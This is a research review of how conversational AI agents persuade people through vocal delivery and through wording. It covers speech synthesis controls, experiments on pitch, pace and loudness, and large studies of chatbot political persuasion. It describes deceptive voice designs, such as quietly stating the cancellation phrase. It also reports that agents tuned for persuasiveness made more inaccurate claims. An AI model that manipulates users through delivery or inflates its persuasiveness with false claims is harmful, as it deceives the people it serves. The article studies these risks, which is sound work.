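# How the voice and wording of conversational agents influence people's decisions

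## How a talking agent can influence a decision, and how influence is measured

A conversational agent is software that holds a dialogue with a person in text or speech. A voice agent is one that speaks. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). That count includes people who dictate a question and then read the answer. Voice agents also answer business phones. The review site Yelp uses one for restaurant reservations and food orders, according to its technology chief in OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

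Some of these conversations end in a decision, such as which product to buy, whether to share a location, whether to give to a charity or how to vote. Persuasion means changing a person's attitude, intention or choice through communication, whether fair or unfair. An agent can persuade through its wording, which covers arguments, facts, style, framing, timing and the order of options. An agent that speaks can also persuade through vocal delivery, which covers pitch, pace, loudness, intonation, pauses and voice quality. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, make much the same distinction between content and delivery in their knowledge-based persuasion model, a framework for generative AI agents.

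### From a question to a spoken recommendation

Suppose a customer asks a shop's voice agent for headphones under 60 dollars, and the agent recommends a pair that costs 45. In the most common design, a speech recogniser turns her question into text, a large language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech program turns the reply into sound. *Real-Time Short-Response Selection for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes the second step as a function of two inputs, the recognised words and a prompt (the operator's written instructions). The shop controls only the prompt, where one line could make the agent name the shop's own brand first, mention that stock is running low, or leave out the battery life. These are all changes to the wording, made before the reply is turned into sound.

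W3C's *Speech Synthesis Markup Language*, a web standard, lists six further steps for reading the reply aloud. The synthesiser reads any control tags in the text, works out where sentences and paragraphs begin, and expands written forms, so that "$45" becomes "forty-five dollars". It then converts the words into phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another, sets the prosody (rhythm, stress and intonation), and produces the sound wave.

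The tags let an author change the delivery without changing the words, for instance by stressing a word, inserting a three-second pause or raising the pitch. One of W3C's examples slows the voice to 90% of its normal rate while it reads out a price. A designer might slow the voice so that the customer catches the price, or speed it up to make the price easier to miss.

How well such instructions work depends on the synthesiser. Older systems join recorded fragments of speech and allow some adjustment of pitch and timing, but the W3C standard permits them to ignore a change that would spoil the sound. *Towards Controllable Speech Synthesis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Xie, Rong and colleagues, 2024) explains that in neural systems, a trained network predicts the acoustic features of the speech from the text, and a vocoder turns those features into a waveform. Developers can control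 these systems with tags, with a short recording whose style the system copies, or with a plain description such as "speak calmly".

Experiments on delivery are much easier to run when a researcher can play two groups the same sentence in the same voice with only one quality altered. Describing the voice in words gives less control. A request for a warm voice may change pitch, pace and loudness together, so a researcher who compares "warm" with "neutral" cannot tell which of them made the difference.

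Engineers call the three-program design cascaded, or chained. Most practical spoken systems still have this form, according to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026). The design gives developers control, and OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends it to anyone who wants to store the transcript, run policy checks before the agent replies, or replace one component without changing the others. Its drawbacks are delay, which builds up at every stage, and lost information. *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?* (2026) notes that emotion and prosody disappear when speech becomes text. If the headphone customer sounds doubtful, the language model receives the same words as if she had sounded sure.

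Other systems use a single model that takes in audio and produces audio, with no clear boundary between the stages. The newest can speak without waiting for the customer to finish. OpenAI's GPT‑Live, released in July 2026, processes incoming sound while it produces its own, and computes many times a second whether to speak, wait or interrupt. It can also say "mhmm" while the customer is talking. Designers can therefore adjust timing and small signs of attention. GPT‑Live passes harder questions to a separate text model. OpenAI advises developers to keep speaking style in the live model's prompt and business rules in the text model's, so what to recommend and how to sound remain partly separate.

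In direct systems, an instruction to change the delivery can still change the wording. OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* (2026) includes a sample prompt that asks for faster speech and adds that the content must stay the same. The same passage groups brevity with cadence as speaking style, although shortening an answer changes what the agent says. Researchers who tell such a model to "sound brisk" need to compare transcripts before they attribute any effect to the voice.

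A direct model receives the sound of the customer's question but may not adapt to her tone. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) tested two speech models, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, and found that they behaved much like a program that transcribes first and then answers. Ultravox was almost indistinguishable from such a program built on the same language model. Both models retained vocal cues internally but failed to use them, which the study attributes more to training objectives than to design. Neither is a leading commercial system, so the result may not apply to products like GPT‑Live.

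### The qualities of a voice

Five qualities recur in the research, and only some of them have a natural unit.

| Quality | What it is | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | How high or low a voice sounds; it follows mainly from the fundamental frequency, in humans the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate | Hertz (cycles per second); semitones for differences |
| Speech rate | How quickly the words follow one another | Words per minute or syllables per second; in markup, a percentage of the normal rate |
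| Loudness | How strong the sound seems; it depends largely on the amplitude of the wave | Decibels for the physical level |
| Intonation | The movement of pitch across a phrase, such as a rise at the end of a question | No single unit; a curve of pitch over time |
| Timbre | What distinguishes two voices with the same pitch and loudness | None |

A semitone is a step of about 6% in frequency, so raising a 200-hertz voice by one semitone brings it to roughly 212 hertz. A change in decibels is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the new amplitude to the old. Adding 6 decibels therefore about doubles the amplitude, although most listeners would not call the result twice as loud. Timbre is harder to quantify this way. Engineers alter it when they make a synthetic voice sound older, more nasal, or male instead of female, and this usually changes the pitch too.

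Listeners draw conclusions from these qualities. *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence* (Guyer, Briñol and colleagues, 2021) reviews research in which people rated speakers as more confident when they talked faster, louder and at a lower pitch, and when their intonation fell at the end of a sentence. But the same sound doesn't always have the same meaning. For example, a voice that is low because the speaker has a cold is unlikely to sound confident.

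### Three ideas from psychology

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, holds that persuasion works differently depending on how much people think about a message. Petty and Cacioppo call this thinking "elaboration". People do more of it when the matter is important to them and they have the time and quiet to consider it. When they are distracted or indifferent, they rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that headphones are good because the agent sounds sure. When they think carefully, the voice can still make their thoughts more favourable, strengthen their confidence in thoughts they already have, or serve as evidence, as when a confident speaker advertises a course in public speaking. Between these extremes, it can change how much they think. Guyer and colleagues conclude that a confident voice can increase persuasion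 in one setting and reduce it in another, for instance by discouraging people from examining strong arguments. Attitudes that people reach by careful thought also last longer and predict behaviour better. The model allows a voice to act in so many ways that it can fit almost any result after the fact, so it explains little unless researchers controlled or measured how much their listeners were thinking.

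*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how consumers learn about marketers' goals and tactics and use that knowledge to cope with them. A customer who hears that only two pairs of headphones remain may recognise the tactic, discount the remark and think less of the shop. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) traces how widely the idea has spread through consumer psychology and advertising research. Most of that research links persuasion knowledge with scepticism, but *Beyond Skepticism*, an article in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, reports four studies in which using it could make a persuasion attempt more credible. This knowledge probably protects people better against wording than against delivery. People have learned from years of advertising to spot "while stocks last", but few have practised noticing when a voice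 slows down for one option and hurries through the next.

A third idea is that people treat computers as social actors. They thank them, warm to their praise and feel some obligation to return a favour, even though they know they are dealing with a machine. Vonschallen and colleagues describe a version by the researcher B. J. Fogg, who argued that cues such as language, emotion, personality and social role trigger automatic social responses, and that a computer can therefore influence people with the same techniques they use on each other. Whether this is true of voices matters because much of the evidence on pitch and pace comes from recordings of human speakers. Those findings apply to talking machines if listeners respond to them as they would to a person, but may not if people discount a machine's confident tone because software sounds equally sure about everything.

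### Four outcomes that studies often blur

Studies of "persuasive" agents may measure any of four things. The headphone customer might come to like or trust the agent. Her attitude to the headphones might improve. She might state an intention, for example by rating her likelihood of buying them at six out of seven. Or she might make a choice with consequences, by paying the 45 dollars.

A customer can enjoy talking to an agent without thinking any better of the product, or like the product without buying it. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model* (Petty, 2020) lists attitudes as one of four influences on behaviour, along with norms (what other people think), habits, and skills or abilities. A customer who has bought the same brand for ten years, or whose bank account is empty, may not act on a new opinion. Conversely, a customer in a hurry may accept the agent's first suggestion without forming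 any view of the agent or the product.

In many experiments, people pick a product on a screen but no money changes hands. Such a choice is closer to a stated intention than to actual behaviour, because the participant loses nothing by choosing badly. Trust ratings are even further from a purchase. They can help to explain why a voice worked, and in Vonschallen and colleagues' model, attitudes to the agent and to its message jointly determine how well it persuades. But a study that measures only trust does not test whether the agent persuaded anyone.

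### The same result in three forms

In a hypothetical test, 400 customers ask a talking agent for headphones. Half hear the recommendation in a neutral voice, and 40 of those 200 (20%) buy the recommended pair. The other half hear the same words in a livelier voice, and 60 of them (30%) buy it. The difference is 10 percentage points, or ten more buyers per 100 customers. The relative increase is 50%, because 10 is half of 20.

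An odds ratio compares the odds of buying with each voice. The odds are the number of people who bought divided by the number who did not, which gives 60/140, or about 0.43, for the lively voice and 40/160, or 0.25, for the neutral one. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.71, where 1 would mean no difference. People who heard the lively voice were 50% more likely to buy (30% bought, compared with 20%), but readers often misread an odds ratio of 1.71 as a 71% increase.

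The starting rate has a large effect on two of the three measures. In each row below, the voice persuades ten more customers in every hundred.

| Buyers, neutral → lively voice | Percentage points | Relative change | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% → 12% | 10 | +500% | 6.68 |
| 20% → 30% | 10 | +50% | 1.71 |
| 80% → 90% | 10 | +12.5% | 2.25 |

A low starting rate also means that a few customers' choices can greatly change the relative figure. Two per cent of 200 customers is four people. If four more had bought after hearing the neutral voice, the relative change would have dropped from 500% to 200%, but the gap only from 10 points to 8. A low starting rate inflated one of the relative figures in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 36 people. It reported one increase as 2,027.6% and another as 240.5%, although in percentage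 points the two were close, at 58.8 (from 2.9% to 61.7%) and 54.6 (from 22.7% to 77.3%).

Every measure of influence is less precise when the sample is small. With 200 customers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the rise from 20% to 30% (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) is about 2 to 18 percentage points. With 20 in each group, the same percentages would give an interval from a 17-point fall to a 37-point rise.

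People who study talking agents disagree about where their influence comes from and how strong it is. One view is that the voice itself influences people, because listeners use pitch, pace, tone and apparent identity to judge whom to trust and follow. Another is that the influence comes mostly from arguments and facts, and that the voice adds little to the effect the same words would have on a screen. A third is that agents have limited influence in everyday use, because people outside an experiment have habits, preferences and other sources of advice, and can ignore the agent.

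## The case that the voice itself moves people

The argument that the voice itself moves people starts from the observation that listeners often recognise persuasive wording and resist it. *How the Voice Persuades* (Van Zant and Berger, 2019) gives examples from earlier advertising research. Saying that a product "exceeds your needs" is sometimes less persuasive than saying it "meets your needs", and a claim about shoes is less persuasive when it ends with "aren't they?".

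An assured tone of voice is harder for a customer to dispute than a claim about battery life, which she can check. She might not notice that the speaker's delivery is meant to persuade her, or she might notice and not mind because the speaker sounds sincere. Van Zant and Berger ran four experiments to test whether vocal delivery persuades people and, if so, which of these explanations is right.

### Four experiments with human speakers

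The speakers were ordinary people at American universities. Each read a short text aloud twice, once normally and once in a way that might persuade a future listener. They could not change the words but could say them in any style, and a successful attempt earned them a place in a raffle for a $50 gift card. Each listener heard one recording online.

| Experiment | Listeners | What they judged | Normal voice → persuading voice |
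|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 713 | A smart TV, rated from 1 to 7 | 5.01 → 5.17 |
| 2 | 1,104 | The same TV, rated from 1 to 7 | 4.78 → 4.98 |
| 3 | 1,086 | A task of reading emotions from faces, rated from 1 to 7 | 4.51 → 4.86 |
| 4 | 1,313 | Whether to do that task or a different one | 76% → 81% chose it |

The persuading voice did slightly better every time. The fourth result matters most here because these listeners were choosing how to spend the rest of the session. With the persuading voice, five more in every hundred took the speaker's recommendation (odds ratio 1.40, 95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.83).

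The experiments also tested whether the persuading voice still works when listeners know that someone is trying to persuade them. In the first, half of them read that the manufacturer had paid the reviewer. In the second, half heard the speaker say she wanted to convince them to buy the TV. Both warnings made people like the TV less, by 0.18 and 0.38 of a point, but Van Zant and Berger found no sign that either one weakened the effect of the persuading voice. In the third and fourth experiments, they asked listeners whether the speaker was obviously trying to persuade them, and people who had heard the persuading voice agreed more strongly. Because listeners noticed the attempt and the voice still worked, its effect in these recordings can't be explained by people failing to notice it.

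Persuasive wording worked less well than a persuasive voice. In the third experiment, the speakers wrote their own texts, and half had instructions to make them persuasive. Listeners spotted these attempts about as easily as the vocal ones, but rated the task no higher (4.65, against 4.73 for the ordinary texts). This is a weak test of wording in general, because the writers were amateurs with three to six sentences and little to argue about. A language model with relevant facts may do much better.

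Van Zant and Berger then used a phonetics program to measure how the speakers had changed their voices. In 188 recordings from the first three experiments, people who were trying to persuade spoke louder, at a higher pitch and a little faster, and varied their loudness more. Only the two changes in loudness were associated with more favourable attitudes. A follow-up recorded 44 new speakers with clip-on microphones, which stay at the same distance from the mouth. Loudness rose by one decibel (about 12% in amplitude) and pitch by 0.9 of a semitone (about 5% in frequency), but the faster pace did not reappear. The higher pitch is surprising because listeners usually associate confidence with a lower one.

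Loudness accounts for only a small part of the effect. When the analysis controlled for both loudness measures, the standardised effect of the persuading voice on attitudes fell from 0.10 to 0.09. Most of what made these voices persuasive was therefore something the program did not capture, and making a voice one decibel louder would reproduce little of the effect.

Apparent confidence explains more. In every experiment, listeners thought the persuading speakers sounded surer of their opinion. Once the analysis held perceived confidence constant, the effect of the voice was no longer statistically detectable in three experiments and shrank by more than half in the other. The fourth experiment also examined why confidence helps. Listeners' belief that the speaker had really enjoyed the task explained the link between confidence and choice. The persuading speakers also seemed more likeable,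 more knowledgeable and slightly pushier, but none of these impressions explained the link. Listeners rated the persuading speakers as more sincere too, at 5.61 out of seven against 5.10.

Listeners were randomly assigned to recordings, so the finding that delivery changed attitudes and choices is solid. The explanation that perceived confidence caused the change is less secure, because Van Zant and Berger measured perceived confidence but did not control it. A listener who already found the TV appealing may have judged the reviewer to be more confident as a result. The fourth experiment also used only two speakers. The researchers picked them because their loudness changed by a typical amount while their other vocal features stayed fairly steady, and they concede that the pair may have been unusually persuasive.

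### Fast talkers

Research on speaking pace is older and more contradictory. Miller and colleagues (1976) reported that people found faster speakers more credible and more persuasive. Apple and colleagues (1979) also found an advantage for faster speech. Chaiken (1980) took the 1976 result as support for the view that people often accept or reject a message because of cues outside its content.

Later studies had mixed results. *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages* (Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) lists eleven papers in which faster speech increased persuasion, including the two earlier ones. In other studies, listeners found fast talkers less kind and dependable or paid less attention to what they said, and still other studies found no general advantage for fast or slow speech. Some of the inconsistency comes from how researchers varied speed, since a speaker who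 tries to talk faster may also become louder or higher-pitched, and early techniques for compressing a recording could distort the voice.

The effect of speaking speed also depends on the strength of the argument. Smith and Shaffer (1995), in *Speed of Speech and Persuasion*, played people strong or weak arguments at 180 or 220 words a minute. Listeners distinguished less between strong and weak arguments at the faster speed. Speaking faster can therefore make a weak argument more persuasive and a strong one less so.

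Guyer and colleagues tested a wider range of speeds. In their first experiment, 332 Canadian students heard a woman argue for a scheme that would cut tuition fees for students who worked part-time for the university. Some heard strong arguments, such as smaller classes, and others heard weak ones, such as a better-looking campus. Software set her speech to 113, 148, 192 or 197 words a minute without changing her pitch or intonation. Ratings of her confidence rose from 2.95 out of seven at the slowest speed to 5.89 at 192 words a minute, then fell to 5.39 at 197. The advantage of strong arguments over weak ones was smallest at 113 words a minute, largest at 148, and in between at the two faster speeds.

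A drop of half a point for five extra words a minute looks too steep to take literally. But Guyer and colleagues found the same general curve when they combined six studies with 3,958 participants. Speaking faster helped up to a point, then helped less or did harm. This could reconcile many older results, since most researchers compared only two speeds and may have picked them from different parts of the curve.

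There is probably no single best pace, however. José Benki and colleagues studied real telephone survey requests. The science journalist Nicholson reported that callers who spoke at about 3.5 words a second (210 a minute) did better than slower or faster ones. That is faster than the pace at which Guyer and colleagues' speaker began to sound less sure of herself. Callers who paused often also did better than perfectly fluent ones, and varying the pitch made no difference. The callers chose their own pace, so the successful ones may have differed in other ways.

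### From human speakers to synthetic voices

A designer can test and control a synthetic voice more precisely than a salesperson can control their own. Van Zant and Berger's speakers changed several qualities at once, including raising their pitch, which didn't make them more persuasive. With a synthetic voice, the designer can keep the words fixed, change one quality by an exact amount and see how customers respond. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 76% to 81% in the share who follow a recommendation requires about 1,050 people in each group, and a busy service could run that test in a day. The agent can then use the more effective delivery in every conversation, while a salesperson might get tired or bored. Among a million customers, a five-point gain would mean 50,000 more people following the recommendation. The designer could also use a different voice for each customer, such as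 one that resembles the customer's own.

This control has limits. Customers set the volume on their own phones and speakers, so the designer mainly controls how loudness changes from one word or phrase to the next. A persuasive style also may not break down into separate settings. According to *Persuasive Synthetic Speech* (Dubiel, Oplustil Gallegos and colleagues, 2020), engineers used to make voices more expressive by changing pitch and other features by rule, but this damaged the sound. They now usually train the system on recordings of people who speak in the desired style. The resulting voice copies the whole style, including whatever made it persuasive, but the engineers may not know what that was.

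The biggest doubt is whether findings about people apply to machines. In Van Zant and Berger's account, an assured voice persuades because listeners conclude that the speaker really enjoyed the task. Software has never used a TV or headphones, so a customer who keeps this in mind learns nothing about the product from the software's tone. The tone might still influence her out of habit, if people do treat computers as social actors.

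Direct comparisons of human and synthetic speech have given mixed results. Dubiel and colleagues review three studies by Stern and colleagues. The first, from 1999, found little difference in persuasion, although people generally preferred the human voice. In the second, from 2004, arguments in a human voice were more persuasive. In the third, listeners who knew that a computer was speaking rated synthetic speech almost as favourably as a human voice. All three used synthesisers that sounded much less natural than current ones. They also compared human voices with synthetic ones, so they don't show whether a more confident synthetic voice persuades better than a less confident one.

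Dubiel and colleagues addressed that question more directly with an agent that helped people book flights. They trained one set of synthetic voices on professional debaters arguing about controversial topics, and another on audiobook readers. Thirty online listeners ranked three voices of each kind by how persuasive they sounded. The researchers expected the fastest and most varied debating voice to rank highest, but listeners preferred the slowest, at about 200 words a minute. From the audiobook set, the researchers chose the fastest voice, at about 244 words a minute.

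Twenty-six people then booked four flights each by talking to the agent, 13 with each voice. A hidden researcher selected the agent's replies. The agent offered two flights that differed in airline and price. Whichever one a participant picked, the agent suggested reconsidering and gave a reason, for example that *The Guardian* had reported possible strikes at that airline.

Participants rated the debating voice as more truthful and more involved, but saw no clear difference in how knowledgeable, powerful or accurate the two speakers seemed, or in how convincing the message was. Although the debating voice improved some impressions of the agent, participants followed its advice equally often with each voice, 21 times out of 52 (about 40%).

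The study was too small to show that the voice had no effect on behaviour. With 52 decisions for each voice, the data are consistent with a true difference of up to about 19 percentage points in either direction, and more once the calculation allows for each person having made four of the decisions. The study could not have detected an effect as large as the one Van Zant and Berger found. The difference in ratings is also less certain than it looks, because the reported effect sizes imply that the analysis treated 104 questionnaires as if they came from 104 people. The comparison also didn't isolate delivery, because the two voices came from different speakers, differed in pace, pitch and sound quality, and were both expressive. Later experiments that alter only the delivery of a synthetic voice are a better test.

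### What experts expect designers to do

Some researchers worry more about delivery that makes an option hard to hear than about a confident tone. In *Exploring Deceptive Design Patterns in Voice Interfaces*, Owens, Gunawan and colleagues (2022) looked for deceptive design patterns, or ways a voice agent could steer people against their own interests. They served as their own expert panel, having studied deceptive design, voice assistants or problematic online content. They brainstormed examples, some from real products and some imaginary, and used them to identify six properties of voice interfaces that designers could exploit.

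One of the six is the ability to change volume, tone or voice in the middle of an answer. The others concern voice interfaces more generally. People may have to finish a task on a website, can't see which commands are available, and may not know whether they are talking to the assistant or to another company's app. They also have to listen to the options in the order the agent gives them, and anyone in the room may hear the device whether they want to or not.

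To illustrate the first property, the panel invented an exchange in which a customer asks to cancel a membership. At normal volume, the agent lists the benefits she would lose and tells her what to say if she wants to keep them. Then it quietly gives the phrase for cancelling. The quiet instruction would work differently from the confident voices in Van Zant and Berger's experiments, where listeners could tell that someone was trying to persuade them. It helps the company only if the customer misses it or finds it too much trouble to ask again.

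Owens and colleagues then surveyed 93 American smart-speaker users, each of whom judged three of twelve exchanges. Of those who heard the quiet version, 37.5% called it problematic, compared with 25% of those who heard the same words at a constant volume. Each group had only about two dozen people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. One participant noticed that the sales pitch was louder than the instructions for cancelling. Another saw no problem because they "could understand what the voice assistant said". The panel considered six of the twelve exchanges deceptive. Participants called those exchanges problematic in 41% of their answers, compared with 8% for the others.

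These answers show what people think of such designs, and the panel's list shows what specialists expect companies to try. Owens and colleagues did not test whether a quieter option keeps anyone subscribed, leaving the effect on decisions to later research.

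## The case that arguments and facts do most of the persuading

The main reason to think that a voice agent's influence comes mostly from its arguments and facts is that chatbots can change people's opinions through writing alone, without pitch, pace or tone of voice. The largest experiments on the subject appeared in *Science* in 2025. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 UK adults for three experiments in which 19 language models argued in writing about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statements again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. It was 11.8 points for the most persuasive model,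 a March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

The percentage points that Hackenburg and colleagues report are points on an agreement scale. A ten-point effect means that the average answer moved by a tenth of the scale, not that ten more people in every hundred changed sides.

### What made the agents more persuasive

The researchers gave each agent one of eight instructions. The simplest was "Be as persuasive as you can". Others were to tell stories, to appeal to the person's own moral values, or to use deep canvassing, a technique in which canvassers draw out people's experiences and listen without judging them. The most effective was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the simple instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing were less effective than the simple instruction.

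Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text, also increased persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which predicted how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the agent drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. They report that this raised the effect of a small open model, Llama3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

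According to the study's summary, post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. Both figures are relative increases. The 27% is a rise from 8.34 to 10.60, or 2.26 points. The 51% appears to refer to the small Llama model, and most of the other gains were much smaller.

| Change to the agent | Effect before the change (points) | Gain (points) | Relative gain |
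|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, small Llama model | about 6 | about 3 | about 50% |
| Reward model, small and large Llama models together | 7.3 | 2.32 | 32% |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.34 | 2.26 | 27% |
| Ten times the computing power in training (projection) | 10.6 | 1.59 | 15% |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 | 6% |
| Personalization | 8.5 | 0.43 | 5% |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that post-training and prompting affect persuasiveness more than model size does. The table supports this for open models but not for commercial ones, where the reward model added less than the projected gain from a tenfold increase in computing power. Their better evidence on commercial models comes from comparing two versions of GPT-4o that are thought to be the same size but differed in OpenAI's own post-training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive.

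Personalization did little. The researchers tried three methods, and none added more than one point in any experiment. In the simplest, the agent received the person's initial rating and their explanation of it. In the other two, the researchers also used details such as age, gender and party to train the models.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025, *PNAS*) reports an American experiment that also found little benefit from tailoring. GPT-4 argued against the views of 3,681 people on immigration or school education. Some read one generic message, and others read one tailored to their background and opinions. Two more groups had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or conducted a "motivational interview", asking questions to help people find their own reasons to change. Opinions generally moved by 2.5 to 4 points.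 Neither the tailored message nor the direct argument was clearly more persuasive than the generic message, and the motivational interview was often the least persuasive.

The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2 points or more, so it could easily have missed a benefit as small as the 0.43 points in the *Science* study. Other work is more favourable to tailoring. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* that political advertisements matched to people's personalities kept a persuasive advantage even when a pop-up warned readers about the targeting.

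The two teams disagree more sharply about dialogue. In the *Science* study, conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 2.9 and 3.6 points more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Argyle and colleagues should have been able to detect a difference that large, but did not. One possible explanation is that conversation helps mainly by giving an agent room for more arguments and facts. When Argyle and colleagues had a language model summarise the main argument in each text, the summaries were much the same for messages and conversations. A short exchange that repeats the argument of a single message may add little to it. The motivational interviewer, which often did worst, offered no new information or arguments. If this explanation is right, the *PNAS* result counts against dialogue as a technique but fits the idea that arguments and facts do most of the persuading. But the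 teams also used different models, topics and populations, and any of these could account for the disagreement.

### The quantity of information

To find out why some agents persuaded better, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all versions of the agent tested, and for 75% among models trained by commercial developers.

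These figures show only an association. An agent that makes more claims probably also writes longer messages and sounds better informed, so the count alone can't show that the claims themselves persuaded people. A later set of experiments came closer to testing this by slowing the agent down.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared language models with human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plans for all four experiments before collecting data. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The experts prepared in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses. Participants weren't told whether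 they were talking to a person or a machine.

The agents were more persuasive than every group, beating the debaters by 6.0 points and the canvassers by 5.9 on a 100-point scale of agreement with policies. The gap with debaters narrowed to 4.1 points when the researchers gave them a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments. In the same experiment, the researchers tested an agent that had to write messages about as short as a debater's and wait about as long before sending them.

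| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds between messages | Points behind the unrestricted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Agent held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted agent | 294 | under 1 | – |

The slowed agent, which could write no more than a person, did no better than the coached debaters. It had the same instruction to use information as the unrestricted agent, so it should have kept some of that agent's lead if the lead had come from better choices about what to say. Slowing the agent cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how well the partner understood them or how much they enjoyed the conversation.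 They also found the slowed agent more human, but this evidently wasn't enough to preserve the lead.

The number of claims also explained much of the difference in persuasiveness between people and AI. After adjusting for it, AI no longer had a detectable advantage. This is good evidence that quantity matters, but the restriction changed message length, delay and the number of claims together. People who wait a minute and a half for each short reply may lose interest whatever facts it contains. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which strengthens the case for claims, but a cleaner test would vary only the number of claims and keep length and delay constant.

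It's also unclear why more claims would persuade. Each one might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument a particular person cares about. People might also not weigh the claims at all and take the number of them as a sign of a strong case. In that case, the facts would be a shortcut in Petty and Cacioppo's model, much like a confident tone of voice. So even if information-heavy messages persuade people, those people may not be reasoning carefully about the information.

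### Persuasive claims are often less accurate

A language model with web search rated 81% of the agents' claims in the *Science* study as accurate, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But several changes that made agents more persuasive also made them less accurate. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model lowered the accuracy of the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points.

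Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings they had tested. It would be 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 among people who had disagreed with the agent at the start. The agent would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across the study.

The errors themselves don't seem to persuade people. One model was no more persuasive when told to make up information than when given the ordinary instruction to use facts. That was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the whole study, among agents that made the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were not more persuasive. It seems more likely that the errors occur because a model told to produce a lot of facts runs short of ones it knows well.

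However, false claims may be as persuasive as true ones. In the contests with human experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were wrong (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match). If shoppers are no better at spotting false claims, a wrong battery-life figure would help sell headphones as much as the right one.

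A model can be persuasive without being less accurate. Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and left their persuasiveness about the same. In the later contests, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

### When more facts did not help

An instruction to use facts doesn't make every model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in the United States. It compared the information instruction from the *Science* study with a plain request to persuade. The agents argued about the minimum wage or about university fees for illegal immigrants. The main outcome was the share of people who ended up on the agent's side, so a point here does mean one more person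 in every hundred.

Overall, the information instruction made no difference compared with the plain request. The effect rose from 17.4 to 20.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 10.4 to 13.7 with Grok 4, but fell from 20.4 to 11.0 with GPT-5 and from 17.1 to 12.7 with the older GPT-4.1. The drop for GPT-4.1 is larger than chance would easily produce, while the gains for Claude and Grok are small enough to be noise, so there is better evidence that the instruction can hurt than that it helped these two models.

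Chen and colleagues then had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for their use of ten strategies. Citing named sources and numbers was not associated with how far people's opinions moved. Calls to action, such as suggesting that someone contact a state representative, had the strongest positive association, and GPT-5 used them unusually often when given the plain request. Rebutting people's arguments was associated with less persuasion. These associations don't establish causation, because an agent may be more likely to suggest action to someone who is already being persuaded and to argue with someone who isn't.

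These results may fit together if extra facts help less once an agent already supplies plenty. Newer models may supply plenty without much encouragement. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 checkable claims per message from a newer model, about 2.9 times the average in the *Science* study, although it did not compare the two under controlled conditions. The contests with human experts also suggest diminishing returns, since the unrestricted agent made about 25 more claims than the slowed one and gained 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points per claim, compared with 0.3 in the *Science* study. Diminishing returns wouldn't explain why GPT-5 did so much worse with the information instruction. Perhaps the facts displaced something that worked better, such as its calls to action.

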